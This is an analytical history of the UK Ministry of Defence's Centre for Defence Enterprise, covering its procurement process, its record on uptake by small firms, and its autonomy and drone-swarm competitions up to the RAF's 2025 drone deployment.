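# The UK Centre for Defence Enterprise: its record, its critics and what it left to British military AI

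## How the Centre for Defence Enterprise worked, 2008 to 2016

The Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) was a small office of the UK Ministry of Defence that paid outside firms, universities and inventors to test early ideas with a possible military use. It opened in May 2008 on the Harwell science campus in Oxfordshire and was part of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency. The CDE bought research rather than equipment, and a typical contract ran for some months, cost tens of thousands of pounds and ended with evidence about whether an idea worked. In December 2016 the ministry replaced the CDE with the Defence and Security Accelerator.

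### Why the ministry wanted new suppliers

The Ministry of Defence spends most of its equipment money with prime contractors, large firms such as BAE Systems or Thales that hold the main contracts and buy parts of the work from smaller suppliers. In the year to March 2011, about 13 per cent of its contract spending went directly to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The ministry's White Paper *National Security Through Technology* (2012) defined these as businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A small firm can rarely deliver a whole ship or weapon system, and the ministry lacks the staff to assemble one from parts, so it pays a prime contractor to do the assembly and carry the risk.

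The Ministry of Defence's *Maximising Benefit from Defence Research* (2006) reported that research spending had fallen by 30 per cent in real terms since 1994–95, while the defence budget as a whole had fallen by 4.5 per cent. Research spending had levelled out at about £500 million a year, and the ministry had already committed up to 83 per cent of it at the start of each financial year. Civil markets were driving more and more of the technology that mattered to the armed forces. The review called for more competition for research contracts, partly to bring in new suppliers. Lord (Paul) Drayson, then the minister for defence procurement, wrote the foreword.

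A year later the Ministry of Defence's *Innovation Strategy* (2007) set out the obstacles. It criticised the ministry's own aversion to risk and its buyers' habit of reusing the same contract terms whatever kind of research they were buying. Much research ended as paper reports, and military customers struggled to picture anything useful coming from them. Long tenders cost small firms more than they could afford, and buyers doubted that such firms would last long enough to keep supplying them.

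By then the ministry had tried two remedies. In October 2006 it opened the Competition of Ideas, which invited research proposals through a website with a simplified bidding process. It received over 450 proposals and offered 66 contracts worth about £11 million, 22 of them to universities and 19 to SMEs. The other, the Grand Challenge, was a contest to build a largely autonomous system that could search an urban area about 100 metres square within an hour and report threats such as marksmen and improvised bombs. The ministry funded six teams from 23 proposals. The CDE's later procedure looks much more like the Competition of Ideas, with its web form and assessment by the ministry's own experts.

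In a March 2012 speech, *Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) showcase*, the defence equipment minister Peter Luff called the office the "brainchild" of Drayson, an engineer and entrepreneur who had served in the previous Labour government. Luff said Drayson had seen that people with useful ideas "very often weren't aware that their ideas could help defence". Baroness Taylor, who had by then taken over the equipment brief, attended the opening on 29 May 2008. The Ministry of Defence's announcement, *Centre for Defence Enterprise* (2008), presented Harwell as a pilot. It was to be a physical centre modelled on a commercial science park, where inventors would meet investors and start new businesses. The ministry ruled out entering joint ventures itself. At the first seminar, it asked participants how to lighten the kit that soldiers carry, a problem from current operations.

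A few months later, Helen Almey, then head of the office, wrote in her article *Force for the good* that some engineers saw the ministry as "impenetrable" and closed to new businesses. The three founding aims Luff listed fit that complaint: to make the ministry's requirements visible, to inform and support new supply networks and, "above all", to widen the supplier base.

### A small office with no research agenda

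The Centre for Defence Enterprise had 11 staff, according to *About us*, a web page setting out its priorities for 2015–16. The centre funded only novel research and referred anyone with a finished product to the Defence Suppliers' Service.

Such a small team could cover everything from textiles to submarines because others supplied the questions and the expertise. Jono Byrne, who headed the office in 2012, told an interviewer, Mark Brierley, that the CDE had no research objectives of its own. Research teams elsewhere in the ministry worked out what the armed forces would need, and the CDE turned those needs into competitions, found bidders and placed the contracts. Byrne also thought an unexpected proposal could lead the ministry to change a requirement or consider a capability nobody had asked for.

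The CDE's money came mainly from the defence research programme. The Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), a cross-government scheme under which public bodies pay firms to develop new products, contributed up to £1.5 million a year for first-stage work. The CDE aligned itself with the SBRI but kept its own website, procedures and contract terms.

### One proposal, from competition to contract

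Bidders could apply to the CDE in two ways. The enduring competition, at first called the open call, was a permanent invitation to propose any idea with a defence use. Its budget was roughly £2.5 million a year in 2012 and £3 million by 2014. *UK MOD Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE)*, a set of slides by Andy Nicholson (2014) from his time as head of the office, sorts the competition's interests under nine broad headings, including protection, mobility, data and power. By 2015 proposals went forward for assessment in monthly batches. The other route was a themed competition, a time-limited call for proposals on one stated problem, such as detecting airborne chemical hazards. The CDE began these in its second year. It ran 13 in the year before Byrne's interview and was aiming for 19 in the next.

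Before bidding, a newcomer could book a one-to-one "surgery" with CDE staff. In a December presentation, *Centre for Defence Enterprise*, Phil Cavanagh (2012) counted 126 of these appointments since the spring and noted that they filled as quickly as staff could create them. Cavanagh worked for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which had recently become one of the CDE's customers.

Applicants could submit proposals only through a website. Both the proposal and the work it described had to be unclassified. Staff could reject a proposal without assessment if it was too long, lacked scientific evidence or clear deliverables, or repeated a failed bid without obvious changes.

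If it survived that check, it went to a panel. Byrne described assessors who ranged from technical specialists at Dstl to front-line military personnel, and Nicholson's slides allotted each assessor 60 minutes per proposal. The panel marked it against five criteria, which the office explained to bidders in the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *CDE: how your proposal is assessed*:

- impact on defence and security
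- likelihood of exploitation
- advancement of important science and technology
- innovation and scientific quality
- technical challenge

The marks ran from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (outstanding). The ministry used "exploitation" for almost any later use of a result. The reviewers of 2006 had counted timely advice to decision-makers and spread into the civil sector as well as new equipment, and further research could count too. Procurement uptake is much narrower, covering only the purchase of a result for use by the armed forces. The last criterion rewarded difficulty, which is unusual in ordinary purchasing. The office wanted very ambitious work, with tests rigorous enough to show whether the work had failed.

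A moderator read all the marks and comments and recommended funding or refusal. According to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's internal process chart, staff then circulated the recommendations to research managers and to teams in the ministry's equipment-buying arm, any of whom could open the proposal and dispute the recommendation with evidence. The decision was then made at a meeting, based on programme priorities and value for money as well as the marks. Cavanagh said the target for the whole process was four to six weeks from submission.

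Losing bidders received written feedback and their mark on each criterion. The office asked them not to submit the same idea again unless the feedback had encouraged them to.

A winner signed a research contract under which the Ministry of Defence paid the full cost of the agreed work. This was not a grant, though the ministry's press officers used that word in *Innovation on show from the Centre for Defence Enterprise* (2012). Each project got a technical partner, a government specialist who briefed the CDE on progress and filed the final report. Assessors could volunteer for this role while marking a proposal they liked, so some projects had a supporter inside the ministry from the start.

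The firm kept its intellectual property. Almey called the ministry "a generous benefactor" that wanted the right to use the results for defence and left other commercial use to the inventor and any backers. Nicholson's slides identify the clause as DEFCON 705, a standard condition in defence contracts, which Ministry of Defence guidance (2019) describes as the ministry's normal term for fully funded research. Under DEFCON 703, by contrast, the ministry owns all the rights that arise from the work. Keeping the rights mattered to a small company because it could license its results to a prime contractor or take them to a civil market if the armed forces lost interest. The ministry offered the same terms when it advertised the wider SBRI scheme in the Defence Science blog's *Innovators and small businesses welcomed to defence by SBRI* (2015).

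The Centre for Defence Enterprise first funded short projects to prove a concept, under phase 1 contracts. In its enduring competition, it at one time allowed these projects up to £150,000 and 12 months. In 2016 it cut the limits to £90,000 and seven months to restrict phase 1 to proof of concept. Phase 2 was a follow-on contract to develop the best results.

Some firms had in practice been getting follow-on money for years. ITSUS, a small Welsh company working on low-bandwidth military networks, received £50,000 and then £104,000. Intelligent Textiles, which weaves fabric that carries power and data so that soldiers need fewer batteries and cables, had received £234,000 in three stages by 2012.

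### What ministers changed in 2012

In the February 2012 White Paper, ministers praised the CDE for "providing efficient access to innovation" and extended its remit to cover security as well as defence. This allowed it to serve the police, the border authorities and the intelligence agencies. The first call for the intelligence agencies, "Finding the Threat", followed in October. Cavanagh reported twice the usual attendance and a record 174 proposals.

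The Centre was also told to work more closely with the SMEs it funded and to bring them together with prime contractors, so that more of the best results would be used. Respondents to the government's consultation had complained that small suppliers could not reach decision-makers. Small firms also lacked the money to wait for a concept to become a funded programme, or to survive a change of plan.

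That wait is known in the trade as the "valley of death", the gap in money and ownership between a working prototype and a purchased product. Research budgets pay for early work, and equipment budgets pay for products that are ready to buy. In between, an inventor may have something that works in a laboratory or on a test range, but no official is responsible for funding the next step. Officials had written in 2007 that many innovations fail at this stage for lack of funding. The CDE's phase 1 contracts took ideas only as far as the start of the gap, so the inventors it funded were bound to face it.

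The White Paper gave little detail on method, and Luff supplied most of it in his speech a month later. The CDE would hold "marketplace" events at which SMEs could show their results to prime contractors, investors and other departments. It would also mentor the firms it funded and run nine further events to reach companies new to defence. Luff expected the CDE and the ministry's equipment-buying arm to assign "probably four" staff each, whom he called Sherpas, to the effort. The SBRI would provide up to £2 million a year in extra funding for phase 2.

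Luff also promised that from autumn 2012 the CDE's website would show who had won which contract, which both large and small firms had asked for. The CDE did not put the awards for the current and two previous financial years in one place until early 2015.

The Ministry of Defence planned the first CDE marketplace for 1 November 2012 but held it, as a pilot, on 3 December. The second took place in early 2015, and another followed on 6 September 2016, according to the Centre's *CDE Marketplace September 2016* (2016). Graham Wallis, chief technologist of the missile maker MBDA, said in the ministry's *MOD brings businesses together for innovative defence ideas* that CDE backing gave "an assurance of quality" to a large firm choosing among many possible suppliers. MBDA met Flight Applications, a tiny Surrey software company, at the pilot and later invited it into a project on planning cruise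 missile missions.

Phase 2 is harder to date. Luff announced money for it in 2012, but in *Centre for Defence Enterprise marketplace*, a speech at the 2015 event, his successor Philip Dunne called it a "new departure" that had begun only the year before. The earlier follow-on awards were probably made case by case, with phase 2 probably becoming a regular stage of the competitions in 2014.

Closer links with prime contractors also carried a risk to intellectual property. Small companies and academics had told the government that they feared for theirs when dealing with large contractors keen to build new ideas into their own products. In the White Paper, ministers recognised the concern and promised to explore remedies with industry and the Intellectual Property Office, but declined to intervene in relations between a prime contractor and its suppliers.

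### The scale of the work

By late March 2012, nearly four years in, the CDE had received over 3,000 proposals and placed 500 contracts worth just over £23.5 million, an average of about £47,000 each. In December Cavanagh put the totals at more than 4,100 proposals and £36 million, so over a third of the money had been awarded in less than nine months. The growing number of themed competitions probably accounts for much of the rise.

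By early 2015 the office had received 5,508 proposals and funded 907 of them at phase 1, about one in six, which was much the same proportion as in 2012. This funding totalled £55.7 million, or roughly £61,000 per funded proposal.

The last count dates from the autumn of 2016, when the office was preparing to close. Dstl's *Changes to the Centre for Defence Enterprise* put the eight-year total at 1,059 contracts. The three counts are not exactly comparable, because the 2015 figure covers only phase 1 awards, while the 2012 figure includes follow-on contracts such as ITSUS's second.

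These sums were small compared with the rest of defence research. Byrne expected the CDE to handle a little over £10 million a year from 2012. Almey had put the ministry's annual spending in 2008 at around £500 million for research and another £2 billion for development.

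## The record on speed, access and uptake

The Centre for Defence Enterprise kept a good count of its proposals and contracts but much poorer records of what became of them. It is therefore easier to judge how firms applied and how long they waited for an answer than whether the armed forces bought what they developed.

### Speed

In his March 2012 speech, Luff said the CDE could assess a proposal in around 25 days, and occasionally in 15. The Ministry of Defence slides that Cavanagh presented nine months later gave a target of four to six weeks from submission to decision. The two figures may well describe the same performance, since 25 days would be five weeks if Luff meant working days, which he did not specify. He was also talking about assessment, whereas the target included the moderator's review and the meeting that decided which projects to fund. Both figures are weak evidence because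 Luff's was a minister's description and the other was a target. The CDE does not seem to have published how often it met the target or how long a typical bidder waited.

The enduring competition's monthly batches added to the wait, since a firm that just missed one could go most of a month before anyone assessed its proposal.

Firms need a signed contract before they can be paid, and there seems to be no public figure for how long it took to get from a favourable decision to a signed contract. The CDE's simple procedure should have kept that time short. In a 2011 debate recorded in Hansard, *Public Procurement as a Tool to Stimulate Innovation*, Lord Hodgson, who chaired a private equity firm, complained that the documents for a public contract worth £50,000 or £100,000 could be as thick as a small telephone book. Most CDE contracts were about that size, but the CDE took bids through a web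 form.

Decisions may have slowed in later years. The CDE ran many of its competitions under the cross-government SBRI scheme, and the business department's *SBRI Review* (BEIS, 2017) found a growing lag, from late 2013, between the opening of SBRI competitions and the decisions on them. The review's chart covers every department, although the Ministry of Defence ran 123 of the 325 competitions. Part of the gap may also have arisen because departments were launching competitions faster, and the newest ones had not had time to make awards.

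Only individual projects give any idea of how long the armed forces took to start using CDE-funded products. An exercise bike for injured personnel was in regular use within four years of the CDE's opening. The CDE was funding Intelligent Textiles' fabric by 2012, but the product based on it was still in trials in late 2017.

### Access

By September 2016 the CDE had received 6,519 proposals, 57 per cent of them from SMEs. Yet SMEs won only 43 per cent of the 1,059 contracts in Dstl's final count, while larger industry won 29 per cent and academia 28 per cent. This implies success rates of about 12 per cent for SMEs, 20 per cent for larger industry and 23 per cent for academia. The rates are approximate because one idea could earn more than one contract, but the gap is wide.

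Very small and very young firms probably account for most of the gap. BEIS had the applicant's size for about half of all first-stage SBRI applications, across every department rather than defence alone. Firms with fewer than ten staff succeeded 14 per cent of the time, and those with 10 to 49 staff 18 per cent. Medium-sized firms, at 29 per cent, did slightly better than large ones. Firms more than ten years old succeeded with a quarter of their applications, and firms in their first year with a tenth. Older firms may have had better ideas or more practice at writing bids, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

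The SME share of the CDE's money also fell. The slides of December 2012 break down its funding by type of supplier, as a percentage of each year's total:

| Financial year | SMEs | Academia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 52 | 11 | 37 |
| 2009–10 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| 2010–11 | 34 | 24 | 42 |
| 2011–12 | 39 | 24 | 37 |
| 2012–13 (first quarter) | 35 | 34 | 31 |

The last row covers only three months, so a few large awards could have skewed its figures. Over the whole period, universities gained the share that small firms lost, and the share of the larger companies in "other" ended lower than it began. The growth of themed competitions is a likely cause, since academics won 27 per cent of the contracts in them, against 15 per cent in the open call. A call on a stated scientific problem probably suits a university laboratory better than a request for any useful idea.

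Even in 2010–11, its worst full year for SMEs, the CDE gave them 34 per cent of its funding, compared with about 13 per cent of the ministry's direct contract spending. The gap almost disappears when measured by number of contracts. Luff put SMEs' share of the ministry's equipment contracts at around 42 per cent in 2012, almost exactly their share of contracts at the CDE.

How much SMEs won also depended on the subject. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *CDE funded contracts* for 2012–13 lists nine winners in a competition on cyber situational awareness, all of them SMEs. One, Infinite Precision, won three contracts worth under £20,000 each. In a competition on maritime security, QinetiQ, BAE Systems and Thales won three of the five awards. In another, on surveillance and reconnaissance, SMEs won the two smallest awards, which together made up about a fifth of the money. The CDE opened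 its competitions to firms of any size, and the ministry's usual suppliers were well placed to bid where a problem needed radar or sonar expertise.

According to the slides, about half of those who came to CDE events were "new entrants", which suggests that the publicity worked. But events are easy to attend, and neither the slides nor the evidence above shows how many contract winners were new to defence.

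Two firms that won funding praised the CDE. One of the examples Byrne gave Brierley was Intelligent Textiles, whose director, Asha Peta Thompson, called the CDE "a funding body that recognises the little people". Mark Dorn of Frazer-Nash Consultancy said the CDE had given a route to ideas that "otherwise may have struggled to find funding". The office was promoting both firms as success stories, so their praise is weak evidence of what other applicants experienced, especially those who were turned down.

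A BEIS survey of people at a 2017 workshop on the SBRI covers a less selective group, although it spans all departments and had only 43 respondents. Two-thirds had developed a new or improved product, and they liked the full funding and the right to keep their intellectual property. Only four had sold anything to the department that sponsored them, partly because about half had started their projects within the previous two years. Firms at the workshop complained that they had no further funding and no direct link to customers once a project ended.

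### Uptake

The CDE reported that 10 per cent of proposals led to "exploitation", in which it counted take-up by further research programmes, prime contractors and other investors. The figure therefore does not measure procurement uptake. If "proposals" means the 1,059 that became contracts, the figure is about 106 projects. If it means all 6,519 submissions, the figure is about 650, or more than 60 per cent of everything the CDE funded. The lower number is far more plausible, given how few projects received even a second research contract.

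The best outside evidence comes from David Connell, a Cambridge researcher and venture investor who reviewed the SBRI for the government. His *Leveraging Public Procurement to Grow the Innovation Economy* (2017) found that only 7 per cent of the ministry's phase 1 contracts had moved to phase 2. His figures are an imperfect measure of the CDE because they include a few competitions run by the ministry's equipment-buying arm and exclude CDE work outside the SBRI, but the CDE accounted for by far the larger share of them.

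According to BEIS data, the Ministry of Defence placed 904 phase 1 contracts between 2008 and 2016 but received only 214 applications for phase 2, of which it funded 65, or about 30%. Most projects therefore never applied for follow-on money. Some must have produced poor results, but many had no phase 2 to apply for, because 54 of the ministry's 123 competitions offered only phase 1.

The 7 per cent may be somewhat low. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *A Review of the Small Business Research Initiative* (2015), an evaluation for the government's innovation agency, could not identify all of the ministry's phase 2 awards. Dstl also sometimes paid for follow-on work directly. Connell could not get data on the number or value of those contracts, but after talking to Dstl he doubted they amounted to much.

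Other departments took far more of their projects forward. On Connell's averages for 2012–13 to 2015–16, the number of phase 2 awards was 42 per cent of the number of phase 1 awards at the Department of Health, 27 per cent at the Home Office and 6 per cent at the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's phase 2 contracts were also small, averaging £210,000 over the whole period, below the SBRI's guideline minimum of £250,000. Connell thought contracts of that size were unlikely to lead to a purchase or wider commercial success for most technologies. He reported that over a quarter of NHS England's 67 phase 2 projects had led to sales to the health service, but he had no equivalent figure for defence.

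That leaves individual cases, and four of the best documented got to quite different places.

The Frazer-Nash exercise bike went furthest into military use. Blast injuries often shatter the lower leg, and while the bone heals, patients may wear a bulky metal frame that stops them using ordinary exercise equipment. Frazer-Nash designed a bike that therapists could adjust to each leg. The CDE paid £50,000 for the first version and Dstl paid £80,000 for the second. By 2012 the second version was in regular use at Headley Court, the forces' rehabilitation centre in Surrey. It was used at only that site, and its development was funded with research money.

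Intelligent Textiles got closer to a mass-produced product. It had tried snowboarding jackets, among other things, and turned to defence after meeting the Canadian military at a trade show. After receiving £234,000 from the CDE, it won a demonstrator programme from the ministry's equipment-buying arm and licensed its technology to BAE Systems, which built it into Broadsword Spine. In November 2017 Connell said the product was in international trials and being prepared for mass production, with at least six British companies in the manufacturing chain, but he mentioned no order from the British forces.

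The other two were successes of the first marketplace. 2d3 Sensing, an Oxford firm, had developed software that builds a 3D scene in real time to help autonomous vehicles interpret their surroundings. Thales UK later bought parts of the firm's software and, Dunne said in 2015, was considering the rest for possible contracts. This was a commercial sale, but to a supplier rather than the forces. Flight Applications, whose software plots flight paths for unmanned aircraft, reached the stage of having its work used in MBDA's research on planning cruise missile missions. This met the ministry's definition of exploitation, although it was still research.

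Officials seem to have been content to count results of that kind. The December 2012 slides gave as examples of the CDE's "impact" cyber research that had reached a third round of funding and a project to modify keratin fibres that had won a second contract from the ministry's chemical, biological and radiological programme.

Connell's explanation is that Dstl mainly wanted to learn enough about new technology to write better requirements, judge suppliers' offers and negotiate with them, rather than to buy products. CDE projects typically ended at technology readiness level 4, which means testing in a laboratory, on a nine-point scale that ends with equipment proven in service. Dstl rarely paid outsiders to go further unless the need was urgent or peculiar to Britain. Otherwise the ministry relied on prime contractors to find the technology or develop it themselves. Connell called this "entirely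 logical" as a use of Dstl's limited budget, but considered the lack of money for later development a "major missed opportunity" for small British firms.

If he is right about the purpose, a low purchase rate does not by itself mean the CDE failed. A £60,000 study that stopped the ministry from buying the wrong sensor would have been money well spent. But this benefit is even harder to trace than a sale, and the CDE published no estimate of it.

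Earlier involvement by prime contractors may have helped more projects reach phase 2. BAE Systems managed a research programme on autonomous systems for Dstl, with a consortium that included Thales, Rolls-Royce and QinetiQ. The programme's two SBRI competitions, in 2013 and 2014, funded 59 projects at phase 1 and 19 at phase 2, about a third as many. However, the programme may just have had more follow-on money to spend.

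### Criticisms and replies

In May 2011 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported on how government used its buying power to encourage new ideas. UK Parliament's *Innovation and efficiency are complementary, say Lords* (2011) quotes its chairman, Lord Krebs, blaming a culture of risk aversion and burdensome procurement. When the Lords debated the report that September, Krebs said that special schemes accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of public procurement. He wanted departments to look for new solutions in their ordinary buying rather than leave innovation "sidelined into specific initiatives". He named the SBRI and the Technology Strategy Board, the agency behind it, and his committee had examined the Department for Transport most closely. But his argument also applies to the CDE, which was a separate office with its own budget and no power to make the ministry's equipment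 buyers take up what it found.

In 2012 the ministry responded by enlarging the special scheme, adding marketplaces and mentors to connect it to the buyers. In the 2013 Budget the government set the ministry a target of £50 million in SBRI contracts for 2013–14 and £100 million for the year after. The ministry averaged £11.1 million a year over the four years to 2015–16. Some officials told the Manchester researchers that such targets were "simplistic and inflexible". In 2014–15, the best year for the SBRI as a whole, SBRI contracts came to 0.05 per cent of the ministry's procurement budget.

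MPs were more favourable to the SBRI than the Lords had been. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Bridging the valley of death* (2013) described it as apparently successful but too short of funds to meet demand from companies. Some of the committee's witnesses disliked the term "valley of death" because it implied that a firm runs out of money at only one point on a direct route to market. The history of Intelligent Textiles, which included a detour into snowboarding jackets, somewhat supports their objection. The phrase nevertheless remained in use in defence, and the Defence Innovation External Advisory Panel (2018) still applied it to the gap between research and front-line purchases after the CDE had closed.

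Two of Luff's 2012 promises, money for phase 2 and details of contract awards, were relevant to that gap, and the ministry was slow to keep both. Connell's account supports Dunne's date of 2014 for the start of phase 2, because before then Dstl's project managers did not have to plan for follow-on money when they launched a phase 1 competition. A firm that finished its first contract in 2012 or 2013 could not count on having a second one to bid for.

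The Centre for Defence Enterprise announced a single list of its awards in February 2015, more than two years late, although it may have released some details in the meantime. The list started in April 2012, so it left out roughly the first 500 contracts, almost half of the eventual total.

The CDE mainly defended its record by arguing that risky research ought to fail quite often. When Brierley asked what proportion of projects reached the armed forces, Byrne replied that 17 per cent of proposals won funding, but gave no figure for deployment. He said that some high-risk ideas would naturally fail, and that "knowing what doesn't work is still useful". Others, he said, lost out to better alternatives, or the military problem changed before they were ready.

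This is a fair answer about any one project. If every CDE project had succeeded, the office would have been choosing ideas that were too safe. It is less convincing about the whole programme, because the office also wanted its successes to find customers. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD helps small firms showcase defence innovation* (2012) reports that Byrne himself, at the first marketplace, called it "vital" to bring the innovators CDE funded into the defence supply chain. Testing his answer would require knowing how many projects failed for technical reasons and how many worked but found no buyer. The published award lists give the winner, project title and contract value, but not the outcome.

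## From the CDE to the Accelerator: the autonomy competitions, 2015 to 2021

Ministers were still praising the CDE when they decided to replace it. In *Defence Innovation Initiative*, a speech on 16 September 2016, the defence secretary Michael Fallon said that a new Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) would build on the CDE's model. Drawing on the government's 2015 defence review, he argued that private companies had overtaken governments in developing new technology, and that cheap, sophisticated products were reaching Britain's potential enemies. He wanted ideas to get into service faster. He also announced an £800 million Innovation Fund, planned to last ten years and to start paying for projects in 2017. Spread evenly, that was £80 million a year, nearly eight times what the CDE had expected to handle in 2012, although DASA was only one of the bodies that could draw on the fund.

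The ministry had been consulting on the new body since July. More than 500 people from industry and universities joined an online forum and contributed about 200 ideas. DASA opened on 8 December and published *Launch of the Defence and Security Accelerator* (2016) the same day. DASA concluded from the forum's ideas that it should build on the CDE's success. It also promised to help suppliers "overcome the barriers to exploitation" and to work with them from the first concept to possible use. Exploitation was the weakest part of the CDE's record, since the office had claimed it for only 10 per cent of proposals, even on the ministry's broad definition.

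### What DASA inherited

At first DASA was largely the CDE with a new name and a wider remit. It began with 12 staff, about as many as the CDE had, and Dstl still hosted it. Like the CDE, it ran themed competitions and an open call, and it usually paid the full cost of the work and left the intellectual property with the supplier. Bidders used the old web portal until DASA replaced it in 2018–19.

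DASA also took over the CDE's live projects, so some of its early successes were partly the CDE's. In its *Annual Report 2018*, DASA presented a combat tourniquet from the University of Strathclyde as an example of its impact. The CDE had already awarded Strathclyde two contracts worth about £263,000 in total in its March 2016 round, one for a tourniquet and tissue preservation system and one for limb stabilisation.

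The main changes were to the staffing, governance and process around contracts. DASA grew to 36 staff by March 2018 and about 50 a year later. It hired "innovation partners" to find suppliers in each region and set up a team to look for users. Its governing board included the Home Office, the Department for Transport and GCHQ. It accepted ideas at any stage of development, and in some competitions industry could match the ministry's money. DASA also introduced a short contract and reported an average of about three weeks from decision to contract. There is no comparable CDE figure.

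### Autonomy and big data for defence

The first of the two competitions had a commercial aim as well as a military one. It was part of the Innovation Challenge, a £10 million programme that the CDE ran with the Defence Growth Partnership, through which the government and large defence manufacturers try to increase exports. The partnership's UK Defence Solutions Centre helped choose the themes and assess the bids.

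In its *Competition document* (2015), the Centre for Defence Enterprise set four problems. One was navigation for military vehicles, which may have to cross ground with poor or outdated maps, without GPS or sensors whose signals would give them away. Most autonomous vehicles rely on detailed maps made in advance. Another was how a command post with weak communications could search and check large amounts of data without a distant data centre. The CDE also wanted ways to attach a confidence rating to each source, from classified reports to social media, partly so that someone could later examine a decision on legal or ethical grounds. Finally, it wanted software that could sort surveillance feeds before they overwhelmed the analysts.

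The CDE asked for working components rather than paper studies and treated a laptop as the upper limit of computing power. Dstl would not supply data, so bidders had to bring their own or find a substitute, which must have been a handicap for software meant to learn from military sensors.

Bidding closed on 11 November 2015, and the ministry announced the winners about nine weeks later. This was longer than the CDE's four-to-six-week target for decisions, although its timetable had always put the first contracts in early January. The Ministry of Defence's *Winners of £2 million autonomy and big data funding announced* lists 24 projects, which made this the largest competition the CDE had run. SMEs won 16 of the contracts, three of them going to Polaris Consulting. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and now dominates AI, is mentioned in only one of the 24 titles. That project,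 from the vehicle engineering firm Horiba Mira, was meant to help an unmanned ground vehicle work out its location.

Six of the original 24 projects went on to phase 2, a quarter of them, compared with the 7 per cent Connell found across the ministry. Their contracts totalled £2.5 million and averaged about £417,000, roughly twice the ministry's usual size for the second phase. Four of the six went to SMEs. The largest, worth £549,000, paid the Oxford firm Oxbotica to develop off-road navigation that used cheap stereo cameras instead of GPS.

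The other rounds of the Innovation Challenge did at least as well. In *Evaluation of UKDSC* (2018), a study of the Solutions Centre for the business department, Ipsos MORI reported that 12 of the challenge's 35 projects had reached phase 2. Two interviewees thought the new approach had made exploitation more likely, though no analysis supported their view, and another said "the jury is still out".

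For a third phase, applicants had to find a part of the ministry willing to take the work into its own development programme, raise half the money privately and show a clear route to exports. According to Mönch's *Innovative Solutions in Autonomy and Big Data*, a trade press report, ministers announced four winners that November. Only two came from the autonomy competition: Horiba Mira's navigation system and Polaris's route planner for unmanned boats, which used a method modelled on how ants find short paths. DASA's *Annual Review 2018* (2019) put the ministry's share of the four awards at over £4 million and industry's at £6 million. Two of 24 projects had therefore reached the last stage three years after bidding closed. The awards paid for the firms to finish developing their products and were not orders from the armed forces.

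### Many Drones Make Light Work

The CDE introduced its drone swarm competition to bidders on 22 September 2016, six days after Fallon announced the office's successor. At the time, a military drone usually needed at least one person to fly it or closely manage its flight. In its *Competition document* (2016), the CDE asked how a single operator could manage more than ten aircraft working together, and potentially more than 20. It also wanted cheap airframes that a unit could assemble from interchangeable parts just before a mission, and ways to spread one large aircraft's equipment across several small ones.

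Over 140 proposals competed for £1 million. DASA took over the competition, which produced 13 phase 1 contracts and nine phase 2 contracts. For phase 3, DASA's *Competition document* (2018) offered £2.5 million for a complete system rather than more components, and let newcomers bid alongside the earlier winners. DASA ruled out weapons. The system had to include at least ten fixed-wing aircraft, each under 20 kilograms, and keep a swarm in the air for two hours while individual drones joined and left.

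Blue Bear Systems Research, a small British firm, won the contract in January 2019 with a team that included Airbus, Plextek, IQHQ and Durham University. In *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms*, DASA called it the largest single contract it had awarded so far. The ministry had set aside up to £5.5 million for the competition, including the maximum budgets for the first two phases.

In January 2021 Dstl's *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality* reported that the team had flown a swarm of 20 drones at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria. The drones were of five types and carried six types of payload, and they made more than 220 sorties over two weeks. Three operators managed the whole swarm from one mobile control station while also handling the information from the drones' sensors. The drones flew beyond the operators' line of sight.

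Dstl credited the swarm's cooperation to Blue Bear's "collaborative autonomy", in which operators gave the swarm a task and the software coordinated each aircraft's actions. Under DASA's requirements, for example, if one drone detected a suspicious radio signal, the swarm should change its behaviour so that other drones, with cameras or different sensors, could identify and track the source. If a drone failed, the others should replan to cover for it. The aircraft also had to operate without GPS and continue their task if they temporarily lost contact with the control station.

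Dstl reported that the swarm's drones had flown cooperative tasks but published no figures on how many targets they found, how often an operator had to step in or how they coped with jamming. The number of aircraft was not a breakthrough in itself, since US naval researchers had controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, as Robert Tollast notes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Tollast thinks "single operator, multi-platform" describes most current systems better than "swarm", which suggests a group that reacts to new situations without instructions. The Spadeadam trial was more notable for its mix of aircraft and sensors. It needed three operators, although the CDE had originally asked for one.

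### Did anyone buy the swarm?

There is no public sign that the armed forces bought the system flown at Spadeadam. Dstl said only that the work would "inform and de-risk future choices" about swarms. That fits Connell's view that Dstl funded outside research mainly to make the ministry a better-informed customer.

The RAF had a separate swarm project. In June 2020, Gareth Jennings of the defence publisher Janes reported a minister's account of both programmes in *UK reveals progress in 'swarming drone' development efforts*. Many Drones Make Light Work was a Dstl research project funded through DASA, while the RAF's Rapid Capabilities Office was developing a fleet of networked drones. The RAF had re-formed 216 Squadron in April 2020 to operate the fleet.

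The squadron then waited years for equipment. In March 2024 the procurement minister, James Cartlidge, told Parliament that it had completed no tests or trials since 2020, alone or with industry. Its members had only advised on other people's demonstrations, including some with Dstl. Breaking Defense's *UK drone test squadron fails to register a single test since forming in 2020* (2024) contrasts this with a 2021 speech in which the head of the RAF said the squadron had "proved beyond doubt" the value of swarming drones. The Ministry of Defence said that manufacturers owned the drones and had carried out the trials themselves. Cartlidge blamed "competing resources" for the cancellation of one trial planned for June 2023.

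216 Squadron finally received an operational drone in 2025. *Expendable EW drones delivered to the Royal Air Force* (Molinelli, 2025) reports that the squadron declared StormShroud ready for initial use on 2 May. StormShroud is a Tekever AR3 drone carrying a Leonardo jammer, which confuses enemy radar so that crewed aircraft can attack. *UK-made RAF drones become operational*, by the trade body ADS, puts the initial investment at £19 million. The RAF has not disclosed how many drones it ordered. Neither Tekever nor Leonardo was in the Blue Bear team. Lessons from Spadeadam may have influenced what the RAF asked for, but no published evidence shows this, so StormShroud should not count as a purchase that resulted from the CDE's competition.

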